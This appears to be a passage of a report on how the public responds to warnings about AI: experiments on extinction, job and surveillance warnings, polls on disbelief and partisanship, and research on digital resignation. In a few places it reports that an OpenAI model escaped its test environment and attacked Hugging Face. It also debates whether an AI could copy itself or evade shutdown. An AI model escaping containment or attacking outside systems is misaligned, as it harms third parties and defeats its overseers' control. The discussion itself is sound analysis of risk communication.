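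The second experiment tested whether people worry more about a danger when it is close. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes how the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang divided 2,440 American adults into four groups in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions by a given year, which was 2026, 2030 or 2060 depending on the group. The fourth group saw no date.

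Only the 2060 forecast clearly made people more worried about losing jobs. Menon and Zhang suggest that it may have seemed more credible than a forecast of upheaval within two years. According to the abstract, quoted in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the three forecasts together raised concern about unemployment but did not change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. AI has improved a lot since then, so a forecast of rapid change might seem more believable now.

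Information about job losses can also reassure people. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans scientific findings on how automation was likely to affect the labour market, and their concern fell. The findings shifted people's policy preferences in opposite directions, depending on what they had expected beforehand.

In another experiment, American workers who were told the probability of losing jobs to automation became more likely to say they would join a union, but not more likely to say they planned to retrain. This fits poorly with the focus groups. Perhaps people think of retraining first when they discuss their own careers, but see the point of a union when they learn how many others face the same danger. The experiment measured only what workers said they would do.

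Warnings about jobs scored best in a forced choice, and warnings about extinction scored worst. Yet headlines about extinction do raise perceived danger, while in two large experiments warnings about jobs had little or no effect on support for particular policies or willingness to sign a petition. No study described here compared the actions of people warned about jobs with those of people warned about extinction, so the claim that nearer harms mobilise people better is still a guess.

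### Making a distant danger personal

An experiment from October 2026 may suggest how to make an unfamiliar danger feel closer, although it did not deal with dangers from AI. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), participants described their circumstances, and an AI system wrote the start of a story about how an event might affect them. They continued the story themselves, and the system suggested the next few words whenever they paused.

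The story in the first study (1,007 participants) was about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to science funding, and the story in the second (894 participants) was about a cyberattack on satellites. Some participants instead read an expert's story on the same topic, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

| Effect of writing a personal story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite security |
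| --- | --- | --- |
| How close the issue felt, compared with reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the issue felt, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (may be chance) | 0.67 |

Both issues felt closer to participants, but their attitudes changed much more on satellites. The researchers expected this because satellite security is less politically divisive. They also used seven policy questions in the second study, up from two in the first, so the second study may simply have measured attitudes better. As at Harvard, the effects were generally larger among people who knew less about the subject.

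These stories did better than the letters from 2050 that Powdthavee and colleagues tested on American parents, perhaps because participants wrote part of the stories. A similar story about loss of control might begin with an AI agent locking the participant's employer out of its computers. But making the danger feel close solves only part of the problem. Kyle, who expects AI to kill everyone, already feels close to it. A story might frighten him more without convincing him that writing to Congress would help.

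### Comparing the designs

| Study | Participants | What they read or saw | Comparison | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Campaign group's surveys, 2023 | 500 in the US and the Netherlands | Article or video on AI and extinction | Same people beforehand | Average estimate of extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3% |
| Wilson | Pilot group | Three minutes on catastrophic risks | People's own memory | 79% said they were more concerned |
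| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a book talk | Talk and discussion on extinction | Same people beforehand | Average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 in the US and Britain | Five headlines on extinction | Group that read nothing | Perceived capability to cause catastrophe rose by 0.25 to 0.28 on a five-point scale |
| Hou and colleagues | 815 in the US, 97 of them warned | Three articles on severe risks | Answers beforehand; other groups read neutral texts | "Substantial" change in views |
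| Oxford dissertation | 1,200 in the US | Fearful, hopeful or mixed article | Control group | Fear raised perceived risk and support for a pause most |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 in the US | 18 short messages | The other messages | Jobs came first and extinction last |
| Battiston and colleagues | 11,418 in three countries | Political statement on jobs | Group that read nothing | Warning raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points, but not willingness to sign |
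| Menon and Zhang, in UC Merced | 2,440 in the US | Forecast of job losses | Group that got no date | Some extra worry, no change in policy views |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | 1,901 in two studies | Personal story, not about AI risk | Fixed story or unrelated writing | Both issues felt closer; attitudes clearly changed on one |

People who campaign on AI or existential risk wrote or co-wrote four of these studies: the 2023 surveys, Wilson's pilot, the Harvard survey and the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues. None of the four had a comparison group that saw no warning. Their findings may still be right, since the controlled experiments also find that warnings raise perceived danger. But the most impressive figures, such as Wilson's 79 percent, come from the designs most likely to produce exaggerated effects.

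Hoes and Gilardi also included questions about supporting and signing a petition, but their article reports only changes in belief.

### Warnings about surveillance

Very few experiments have tested warnings about AI surveillance or face recognition. None of the studies in the table tested such a warning on its own, and neither topic was among the six themes that Trippenbach and colleagues compared.

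Researchers have mostly asked people whether they approve of surveillance. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, cites a 2019 survey in which 67 percent of people in China accepted face recognition, compared with 50 percent in the United States, 48 percent in Britain and 38 percent in Germany. It also describes a 2024 American study in which almost 70 percent supported tracking the phone of someone who seemed likely to commit a crime, but more people opposed than supported tracking phones at protests or polling places. Nobody in these surveys received a warning, but the results suggest that one would have more effect if it named a use people dislike.

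In an online experiment, researchers asked 30 people to do eight tasks on Facebook while assuming that AI was watching them, and to explain aloud why they agreed or refused to do each one. The experiment can show how people reason when they think they are under surveillance, but not how a news report about police cameras would affect the public.

Researchers have also tested a warning about a different present-day use of AI, political persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) compared people who read a general warning before talking to a chatbot that tried to change their views with people who read no warning. The warning helped protect people. They could use it straight away by being more sceptical in the conversation, without needing a company or government to do anything. People can take some similar precautions against surveillance,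 such as turning off location tracking on a phone, but a driver can't hide her licence plate from a camera.

Researchers could run the missing experiment in a town that is considering cameras, such as Joyce's. They could send a random half of the residents a leaflet about the cameras, with the date of the council meeting and evidence that councils have changed such plans before, and then count how many people from each half came to the meeting.

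The researchers would need a lot of people, because few residents go to council meetings. Suppose that 10 in 1,000 would go without a leaflet and 22 in 1,000 would go after reading one, as in the earlier illustration based on health research. The researchers would need about 1,700 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If a leaflet that described only the danger raised attendance from 10 to 13 in 1,000, they would need about 20,000 in each group. Asking a few hundred people online how worried they are is much cheaper, which is probably one reason most researchers do that instead.

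## Why some people do not believe the warnings

When Ray says that AI is hype, he might mean that it will never be able to do what Coxon describes, that it will be able to but people will keep it under control, or that the companies are advertising and don't believe their own claims. These are doubts about AI's ability, its danger and the companies' sincerity, and removing one may leave the others in place. A demonstration of a powerful new model might persuade Ray that AI is capable but also make him surer that the company is just advertising.

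### How common each doubt is

YouGov (2026) polled 1,099 American adults from 31 March to 2 April on how AI compares with professionals at various tasks and what worries them about AI. The table shows some of their answers alongside those from the September polls by Quinnipiac and POLITICO.

| Doubt | Answer | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ability | AI is worse than professionals at scientific research (YouGov) | 39% |
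| Ability | AI will still be worse at it in ten years (YouGov) | 33% |
| Ability | AI is unlikely ever to become more intelligent than people (YouGov) | 27% |
| Danger | Not concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 38% |
| Danger | Not concerned that AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac) | 25% |
| Danger | Very small or no risk that AI destroys humanity (POLITICO) | 22% |
| Sincerity | AI leaders' warnings are a marketing stunt (POLITICO) | 26% |
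| Sincerity | Little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (Quinnipiac) | 74% |

People expected surprisingly little progress in ten years, but many had little experience on which to base a judgment: 43 percent used AI tools less than once a month or never. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), when companies announce that AI will transform people's lives, many look at their own experience and wonder what the fuss is about. The companies' staff, meanwhile, work with unreleased models.

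AI's record in 2026 refutes doubts about its abilities. AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. An OpenAI model also escaped from the closed environment where the company was testing it and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But these events do not settle whether AI will cause human extinction.

People are much less likely to doubt the danger of surveillance than the danger of extinction. In the YouGov poll, 75 percent were concerned that AI would increase the power of surveillance states, and only 12 percent were unconcerned. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about AI's likely effect on 13 areas of life. Respondents were most pessimistic about personal privacy and data security, where 69 percent expected harm and 6 percent expected improvement. People who campaign against surveillance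 therefore have less disbelief to overcome.

Polls may also count as believers people who have hardly thought about the matter. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 percent called extinction from AI likely. Only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues, and 25 percent of respondents called extinction likely but left AI off that list. Some of this last group may feel helpless, but others probably gave an answer they would not have defended for long.

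The two figures on sincerity are far apart because people can distrust someone and still believe a particular thing they say. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73 percent were concerned about human survival and 74 percent had little or no trust in AI company leaders, so at least 47 percent held both views. These views are compatible, because someone who thinks AI leaders are reckless has more reason to worry when those leaders say their technology is dangerous.

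### Warnings from people who sell AI

Hubinger gave his estimate of the chance of extinction a few weeks before Anthropic went public. Many people took it for a blunder or deliberate fear marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warning people AI could end the world also advertises how powerful it is. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) adds that talk of danger suggests only a few companies can build AI safely, which helps those companies raise money but frightens their customers.

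People discount speakers who stand to gain. In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave schoolchildren a newspaper interview in which either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal argued for giving the courts more power or less. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued, against his own interest, for stronger ones. The head of an AI company seems to argue against his interest when he asks for slower progress, but seems to promote it when he describes how powerful AI will soon be. Amodei does both in one essay, so readers can see it as either self-serving or against his interest.

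Some discounting is reasonable, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose Ray thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI is as dangerous as Coxon says. He thinks a company head would warn people 80 percent of the time if the danger were real, and 60 percent of the time if it weren't, because warnings are good for business. When he hears the warning, his estimate should rise to only about 13 percent:

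(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.08 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 0.13

If he thinks an independent scientist would give a false warning only 20 percent of the time, the same warning from her should raise his estimate to about 31 percent. The estimate goes up in both cases. A suspicious motive is a good reason to give a warning little weight, but it doesn't make the danger less likely than it seemed before.

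Marketing also can't explain every warning. Coxon gave his as he left, and Axios points out that some of the most influential figures in AI, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, have for years given warnings much like Hubinger's. A company head may believe a warning and still be glad it helps sales.

One small test suggests that an event can persuade people who don't believe warnings from company heads. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people reacted to scripts about AI risk. The July script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but did not convince conservatives. The August script described the Hugging Face attack instead. Most participants had never heard of it, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophe no longer seemed to them like fearmongering.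 However, the groups were small, and Engagious, a message-testing firm, changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the attack may not fully explain the change in reactions.

### Party loyalty

In 2023 Republicans were, if anything, more likely than Democrats to believe the warnings. Fortune (2023) reported a poll in which 70 percent of Trump voters and 60 percent of Biden voters thought AI could threaten humanity. In the POLITICO poll of September 2026, which Landymore summarises, 60 percent of Trump voters and 70 percent of Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk. The two polls asked different questions, so the exact reversal of the figures is partly coincidence, but other polling shows the same shift. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while among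 conservatives it was 45 percent in 2023 and 44 percent in 2026.

Much of the increase among liberals may be recent. In the April 2026 poll, 45 percent of all adults were concerned that AI would end the human race, almost the same as the 46 percent YouGov found in a survey of 20,810 adults in 2023.

People often take their opinions from their party. In 2003 the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen published experiments in which students read about a generous or a strict welfare programme. When students knew which party supported the programme, liberals backed even a strict one if Democrats did, and conservatives backed a generous one if Republicans did. Most also denied that the party's position had influenced them. President Trump has dismissed the fear that AI will wipe out humanity, which gives his supporters a similar cue. This may help explain why conservatives did not become more worried when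 liberals did, although none of these polls can show that.

Some people may also disbelieve a warning because they dislike the proposed remedy. In 2014, Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay gave Americans a scientific forecast of global warming and a policy for dealing with it. Among Republicans, 22 percent accepted the forecast when the policy was government regulation, and 55 percent did when it was a free-market policy. Democrats' answers hardly depended on the policy. Most people who warn about AI ask for regulation. Engagious found that conservatives distrusted the idea of "more regulation" but were more open to specific rules.

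The gap between the parties varies widely by question. The table includes the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026, and a September poll from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

| Opinion | Left | Right | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative (Annenberg) | 41% of Democrats | 36% of Republicans | 5 |
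| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (POLITICO) | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters | 10 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives | 17 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | 80% of Democrats | 58% of Republicans | 22 |
| AI's risks are "very serious" (YouGov) | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans | 24 |

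Most Trump voters see a real chance of catastrophe. The 17 percent of Americans who are "almost certain" that AI could wipe everyone out are split evenly between the two candidates' voters. Republicans may also have come across fewer warnings. In the Annenberg survey, 72 percent of them had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 81 percent of Democrats.

### The belief that the world is fair

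Some people believe strongly in a just world, where people generally get what they deserve. A warning that everyone may die, including babies who have done nothing wrong, contradicts that belief, and they may reject the warning to keep the belief.

In 2011, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested how people respond to messages about global warming. In their first experiment, 97 students at Berkeley read one of two articles that began with the same scientific facts. One went on to describe devastation, and the other described possible solutions. The article about solutions made students less sceptical, but the article about devastation made those who believed strongly in a just world more sceptical.

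The article about devastation also left out the remedy, so the students may have been controlling their fear, as Witte's model predicts, rather than defending their view of the world. The second experiment avoids this problem because all 45 participants watched the same alarming videos about global warming. Before the videos, Feinberg and Willer had some of them unscramble sentences that presented the world as fair, and the others unscramble sentences that presented it as unfair. The fair-world group was more sceptical afterwards and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

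The study had only 45 people, so its result could easily be a fluke and needs a much larger replication before campaigners rely on it. Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines raised belief in the danger on average, but there could still have been a backlash among people who believe most strongly that the world is fair. Researchers could check this by adding a few questions about fairness to the next such experiment.

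### False alarms

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early model for writing text, because it feared that people would misuse it. It released the full model nine months later, and no obvious disaster followed. People who remember this may dismiss new warnings from AI companies as false alarms.

The best evidence on false alarms comes from tornadoes. About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where false alarms had been more common, even after accounting for other differences such as the strength of the tornado. When the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries were 14 to 32 percent higher.

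In 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto reported more reassuring findings from a survey of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. Respondents thought tornado warnings were more accurate than they are. Their estimates of the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate in their county, and the actual rate did not predict whether they said they took shelter. Simmons and Sutter had the advantage of counting real casualties rather than asking people what they do, but casualty counts don't show why people failed to take shelter. False alarms probably do some harm, though less than the fable suggests.

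Warnings about AI are harder to judge than tornado warnings, because a tornado warning expires within hours and everyone can see whether a tornado came. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance of human extinction within a decade is compatible with nearly a 90 percent chance of survival, so humanity's survival until 2036 would not show that he was wrong. Many people would probably still count the warning as a false alarm. Extinction warnings also can't build a track record that would convince doubters, because no one would survive an extinction.

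A warning that predicts a specific event can gain or lose trust, because people can check whether the event happens. For example, a company could predict that its next model will be able to break into a particular kind of network, then test the model and publish the result.

### The complaint that extinction is a distraction

Some critics think the warnings do harm even when the people giving them are sincere. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and law at the University of Oxford, has argued that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI already does. The journalist Karl Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, makes a similar argument about the coverage of Coxon's resignation. He thinks the serious problems are companies that use AI to deny people health care or weaken unions, and American regulators who no longer do their job. He complains that words such as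 "corruption" and "deregulation" were missing from the news that week.

In *AI Is Already In Dangerous Hands*, Ed Zitron (2026) objects that Coxon did not mention pollution from the gas turbines that power a data centre, or reports linking ChatGPT to suicides and shootings. He also dislikes descriptions of AI as an unstoppable force, because they make it seem that nobody is responsible for what a company's software does.

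The evidence counts against Bode's complaint as a claim about public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines did not make readers care less about present harms, and even after weeks of coverage of Coxon and Amodei, a Quinnipiac poll found more worry about human misuse of AI than about AI agents. But the complaint is mainly about newspapers and regulators, and testing that would mean counting articles and hearings before and after a famous warning.

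Bode's case against the warnings themselves is weaker. He writes that there is no evidence that software is about to become fully aware and destroy humanity. But an AI system could do enormous damage without being aware, as a computer virus can. He also says that the people giving the warnings lack the credentials to do so, which is hard to defend in Hinton's case. His position is much closer to the warnings than his title suggests, because he accepts that criminals could use AI to develop biological weapons or attack a power grid, and that the fear about the speed of automated hacking is largely genuine.

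### Denial or considered judgement

Trippenbach and colleagues expect people to resist warnings about extinction because people generally avoid reminders of death. Some disbelief probably begins that way. But there are also good arguments against the warnings, and someone persuaded by those arguments isn't in denial.

An AI that can break into a computer cannot necessarily kill eight billion people spread over every continent. AI systems run in data centres that their owners can switch off. Zitron also doubts Coxon's claim that an AI could make ten thousand copies of itself, because a large model takes up terabytes of memory. Hubinger's 10 percent is a personal judgement, since there are no past extinctions by AI from which to calculate a rate. Expert surveys also rely on personal judgement, and they have other weaknesses. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues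 that a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which made headlines for its 5 percent chance of extinction, may have been biased towards alarm. Emily Forlini, a journalist whom Zitron quotes, notes that Coxon offered no documents and named no project that anyone could shut down.

Worried people reply that an AI able to hack could steal the computing power it needs, and that its owners can't switch off copies they don't know about. They add that waiting for proof is unwise because the proof might be a disaster. Informed people who have heard these arguments still disagree.

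Researchers can detect denial in a group by comparing people for whom the same evidence is more or less threatening. In 1987 the psychologist Ziva Kunda had students read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but among men, who were not at risk, consumption made no difference. A study of AI could similarly compare people told that an effective remedy exists with people told that there is none. Whether a remedy exists is not evidence about the danger, so considered sceptics should doubt the danger equally in both groups. If people who hear about a remedy doubt the danger less, some of the doubt is probably defensive. The Republicans in Campbell and Kay's study changed their minds about a forecast in much this way, although their motive was more likely dislike of regulation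 than fear.

Sceptics' reactions to optimistic claims about AI can also help explain why they doubt the warnings. Engagious also tested an optimistic script, and participants did not believe many of its claims about miraculous gains in health and food production. People who are equally doubtful that AI will cure cancer and that it will kill everyone probably have a low opinion of what AI can do.

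The best evidence of whether a particular person is in denial is how he handles an argument. Suppose Ray tells Joyce that he would start to worry if an AI did something harmful that nobody had asked for, and she gives him an article about the Hugging Face attack. He might read it and object, as Zitron and Bode do, that OpenAI was testing the model on hacking challenges, so hacking was to be expected. Joyce could answer that the challenges did not include attacking Hugging Face, and the discussion could continue. If he refuses to read the article and gets angry with her for bringing it up, denial is more likely, although he may only be tired of the subject.

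Joyce may not need to win the argument to get Ray's support for rules on AI. In Engagious' first round of focus groups, people supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Quinnipiac found that only 9 percent of Americans opposed making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Since 25 percent were unconcerned about human survival, at least 16 percent were unconcerned but did not oppose the standards.

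## Why others believe the warnings and think nothing can be done

Kyle has no doubts about Coxon's warning. He expects AI to kill everyone, but he won't write to Congress because he thinks a letter would achieve nothing. There is little research on this attitude to AI but much more on online tracking, which most Americans dislike but put up with.

### Wanting control and not expecting to get it

*The Tradeoff Fallacy*, a June 2015 report by Turow, Hennessy and Draper, describes a phone survey of 1,506 American internet users. Eighty-four percent agreed that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, and 65 percent agreed that they had "come to accept" having little control over it. The researchers mixed these two statements in with others so that respondents wouldn't notice the connection. They counted the 58 percent who agreed with both as resigned. They later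 used the term "digital resignation" for wanting control over what others know about you and feeling unable to get it. Forty-one percent of all respondents were resigned and also believed that what companies knew about them could hurt them.

The researchers wanted to explain why people who object to tracking still hand over their data for coupons. Only 21 percent of the sample accepted such trades in principle, even on a generous measure, although marketers say people consider them fair. Yet 43 percent said they would let their supermarket record their purchases in return for discounts. That share fell when the interviewer described what the supermarket might infer about them. It was 33 percent if the supermarket could tell whether they bought low-fat food, 21 percent if it could infer their family's health and 19 percent if it could infer their ethnic background.

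Turow and colleagues concluded that people who give up their data are more likely to do so out of resignation than because they like the deal. They noted that 57 percent of those who accepted a discount in exchange for their data were resigned, while only 32 percent believed in such trades. But 58 percent of the whole sample was resigned, so resignation was no more common among those who took the discount. The researchers acknowledge that resignation didn't predict who took it. Belief in such trades did, since their percentages imply that about 65 percent of believers took the discount, compared with 37 percent of other people.

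A second survey gives their explanation more support. Turow, Lelkes and colleagues (2023), in *Americans Cannot Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*, questioned 2,014 adults in 2022 and found 74 percent resigned. This time about 51 percent of resigned people would have taken the discount, compared with 34 percent of the rest (again calculated from the published percentages). The rise in resignation from 58 to 74 percent is less certain because the survey changed. The second statement now said "come to believe" instead of "come to accept", and people can believe they have little control without accepting it. Most participants also answered online instead of by phone.

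In 2015, people who got more answers right in a 13-question quiz on marketing practices and the law were more likely to be resigned to tracking, and they were willing to give the supermarket more data. However, willingness rose more steeply with knowledge among people who were not resigned. Some of them may have known what supermarkets do with a shopping list and decided that it was harmless.

In 2022, knowledge made little difference to resignation. About 74 percent of people who failed a longer quiz were resigned, compared with about 77 percent of those who passed. Teaching people how tracking works therefore seems unlikely to make them feel more powerful, though it may help them in other ways.

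Many of the resigned people in the 2022 survey felt powerless as individuals but still wanted the government to act, which is milder than fatalism. Of all respondents, 74 percent were resigned and 79 percent said it was urgent for Congress to regulate how companies use personal information, so at least 53 percent must have been both resigned and in favour of urgent regulation.

### Whether resignation is reasonable

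Draper and Turow (2019) argue in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* that resignation is a rational response to tracking, and that companies encourage it through their routine practices. Protecting oneself takes effort, and the effort often fails. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Faith Cranor estimated that reading every privacy policy one encounters would take 25 days a year. The name "privacy policy" is also misleading. In 2015, 65 percent of people didn't know that a website with one may still share their information without permission.

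Even experts can feel that nothing can be done. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *Privacy in the Era of Big Data*, Turow says he feels resigned because companies have so many ways to track people, though he sometimes uses ad blockers. Blocking one kind of tracker won't stop a company that uses another, such as one that recognises a phone or computer by its combination of settings, which is rarely the same on two devices.

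Companies benefit from this helplessness whether or not they intend it, because people who have given up don't spend an evening changing their settings. Draper and Turow offer a framework for studying the connection, but not evidence that company practices cause resignation. Some evidence comes from 2021, when Apple began to require iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. According to the analytics firm Flurry, most American users refused. Many of them had presumably put up with tracking for years, but they said no when it took one tap. Refusing was so easy that they may have done it without expecting it to work.

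Deciding not to complain can be reasonable for one person but bad for everyone. If each customer decides that complaining is pointless, the company gets no complaints, and marketers can say that people must be happy with the deal. The customers' belief that nothing will change then helps to prevent change. That belief is also sometimes wrong, since several American towns have cancelled contracts for licence-plate cameras.

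### Cynicism, apathy, fatigue and realism

Researchers use several other terms for people who object to surveillance but do little about it. The terms overlap in meaning, but the invented remarks below illustrate the differences by showing how five people respond to the same website notice asking them to accept tracking.

| Term | Typical remark |
| --- | --- |
| Digital resignation | "I'd rather they didn't, but I can't stop them." |
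| Privacy cynicism | "They'll take it whatever I click, so I may as well use the site." |
| Privacy apathy | "I can't be bothered to look into it." |
| Privacy fatigue | "That's the ninth one of these today." |
| Surveillance realism | "That's just how the internet works." |

*Privacy cynicism* (Hoffmann, Lutz and Ranzini, 2016) defines cynicism as a mixture of uncertainty, powerlessness and mistrust that makes protecting oneself seem futile. The idea came partly from focus groups with 96 people in Berlin and Frankfurt, one of whom said that avoiding a digital trail would mean becoming "some kind of dropout living in the mountains". Hoffmann and colleagues think cynicism helps people cope, because someone sure that precautions are useless can keep using a service she distrusts without feeling inconsistent. This resembles fear control, since she feels better but the company still has her data.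 Cynicism may have limits, though. A later German study, summarised in *Data Capitalism and the User* (Grant, 2021), found that internet users did not consider privacy protection entirely futile.

The word "apathy" is often unfair because it suggests that people don't care. Hargittai and Marwick (2016) use it in the subtitle of *What Can I Really Do?*, but the 40 young American adults in their focus groups took many precautions, such as using false names, deleting cookies and leaving things off the internet altogether. The man who asked "what can I really do?" had just said that he might add a few random numbers to a password. Participants expected to lose some privacy whatever they did, but they tried to limit the loss. Hargittai and Marwick also call this attitude "resigned pragmatism", which describes it better.

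Fatigue comes from having to make too many decisions. In 2018, Hanbyul Choi, Jonghwa Park and Yoonhyuk Jung described it as emotional exhaustion combined with cynicism. Having only one decision to make might lead a tired person to protect herself, but a cynic would still expect that decision to be ignored.

Surveillance realism means being unable to imagine an alternative to mass surveillance, even when it makes you uneasy. Dencik and Cable (2017), in *The Advent of Surveillance Realism*, based the idea on the writer Mark Fisher's argument that many people see the faults of capitalism but can't picture anything else. They held ten focus groups in Britain after the Snowden leaks. Participants were uneasy about mass data collection, but many treated it as part of modern life. One young man said, "It's just going to happen. Get used to it, I guess."

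Dencik and Cable also interviewed 11 political activists. Most were critical of surveillance but unsurprised by the leaks. Some thought their groups had nothing to hide, and others saw resistance as a job for technology specialists. An anti-austerity campaigner assumed that the state could find out whatever it wanted about the group's activities. These people were used to demanding changes that others considered unrealistic, so a general lack of interest in politics can't explain their resignation.

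It is less clear whether cynicism stops people from protecting themselves. Wang, Dienlin and Metzger (2026), in *Disentangling the Paradox of the Privacy Paradox on Social Media*, surveyed 1,398 American social media users. People who worried more about companies and governments seeing their information took more precautions against them. The researchers expected this link to be weaker among cynics, but it was slightly stronger. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, it was roughly 0.31 among people who were fairly cynical and 0.17 among people who were not. But in an earlier study by van Ooijen and colleagues, among the more cynical participants, those who felt more at risk took fewer precautions.

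The way Wang and colleagues measured cynicism may explain part of the puzzle. They asked people whether they agreed with statements such as "I am not particularly motivated to protect my private information online", which sounds more like apathy than cynicism. People who scored high also tended to feel more confident that they could protect themselves from companies. Feeling powerless should make people less confident, so many of the high scorers may just have been unworried.

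Wang and colleagues also cite two studies in which people who believed precautions worked were more likely to take them or to plan to leave a service. People's confidence in their own ability to take precautions made no clear difference. Bigsby and Albarracín found much the same pattern in the health experiments they analysed, so explaining a privacy setting more clearly may not help people who expect companies to ignore it.

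### Feelings of control over data and AI

Pew Research Center surveys show how common the feeling of powerlessness is. The AI figures come from parallel 2024 surveys of American adults and of people who work in AI or research it.

| Statement | US adults | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is impossible to go through daily life without companies collecting data about them (2019) | 62% | – |
| They have little or no control over what companies do with their data (2023) | 73% | – |
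| They have little or no control over what the government does with their data (2023) | 79% | – |
| They have little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives (2024) | 59% | 46% |
| They have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively (2024) | 62% | 53% |

Nearly half of the experts felt they had little control over AI in their own lives, though this was a smaller share than among the public. Understanding a technology evidently doesn't let a person avoid it. An engineer who understands hiring software may still have to apply for a job through it.

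These questions only partly measure fatalism about AI. A person who can't keep AI off her phone may still think governments could prevent a catastrophe, and one who expects bad regulation may think better politicians could improve it. In the 2026 polls described earlier, people could say both that AI is moving too fast and that it needs more regulation without thinking that anyone could slow it down. A pollster could find out whether they think so by asking, "If most people wanted to stop companies from building more powerful AI, could they?"

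### Claims that AI is inevitable

People who influence AI policy have often described AI's progress as unstoppable. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Three ideas recurred in the testimony: that AI's progress was inevitable, that AI would bring enormous benefits, and that American companies had to lead its development.

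William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle" because anyone could find the algorithms and send the software across the world. Senator Cory Booker said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of experts' calls for a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcement.

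Leach argues that industry witnesses promoted this view, senators adopted it, and it made restrictions on AI's development seem impossible. The quotations show that both groups talked this way, but not that one persuaded the other. Booker used the metaphor at the first hearing and Dally used it at the third, so Booker can't have picked it up from Dally's testimony. Both may just have used a common phrase.

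Blumenthal's case also suggests that a politician can think a pause is unrealistic and still want strict rules. Less than two months after the hearing, he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop the most advanced AI. Sam Altman had suggested licences at the first hearing. Leach's claim that neither man would consider regulation that limited AI companies' power is therefore too strong. Congress passed no such law, but we can't tell from the hearings alone how much the talk of inevitability contributed to that.

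Her criticism of the argument itself is stronger. Industry witnesses said that nothing could stop AI, but also that heavy regulation could hold back innovation. If rules can slow AI down, its pace is partly a political choice. The genie metaphor also obscures the difference between existing AI and future AI. Nobody can take back a program that thousands of people have already downloaded. But a more powerful successor may require huge data centres and specialised chips, which a government can find and restrict. It may be unlikely that enough governments will agree to do so, but it is possible.

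Some people in the industry have since changed their message. Amodei, who testified at the second hearing, now asks for slower progress, as do the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Their proposals make sense only if people can still influence the pace. But they also describe a race that no company can leave on its own, and a listener like Kyle may remember the race better than the proposals.

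### How certainty can turn into acceptance

In 2012 the psychologists Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons published two experiments on how people respond to restrictions. In earlier research, people had sometimes resented a restriction and valued the lost freedom more, which is called reactance, and had sometimes found reasons to approve of it, which is called rationalisation. Laurin and her colleagues suspected that the response depended on whether the restriction was certain.

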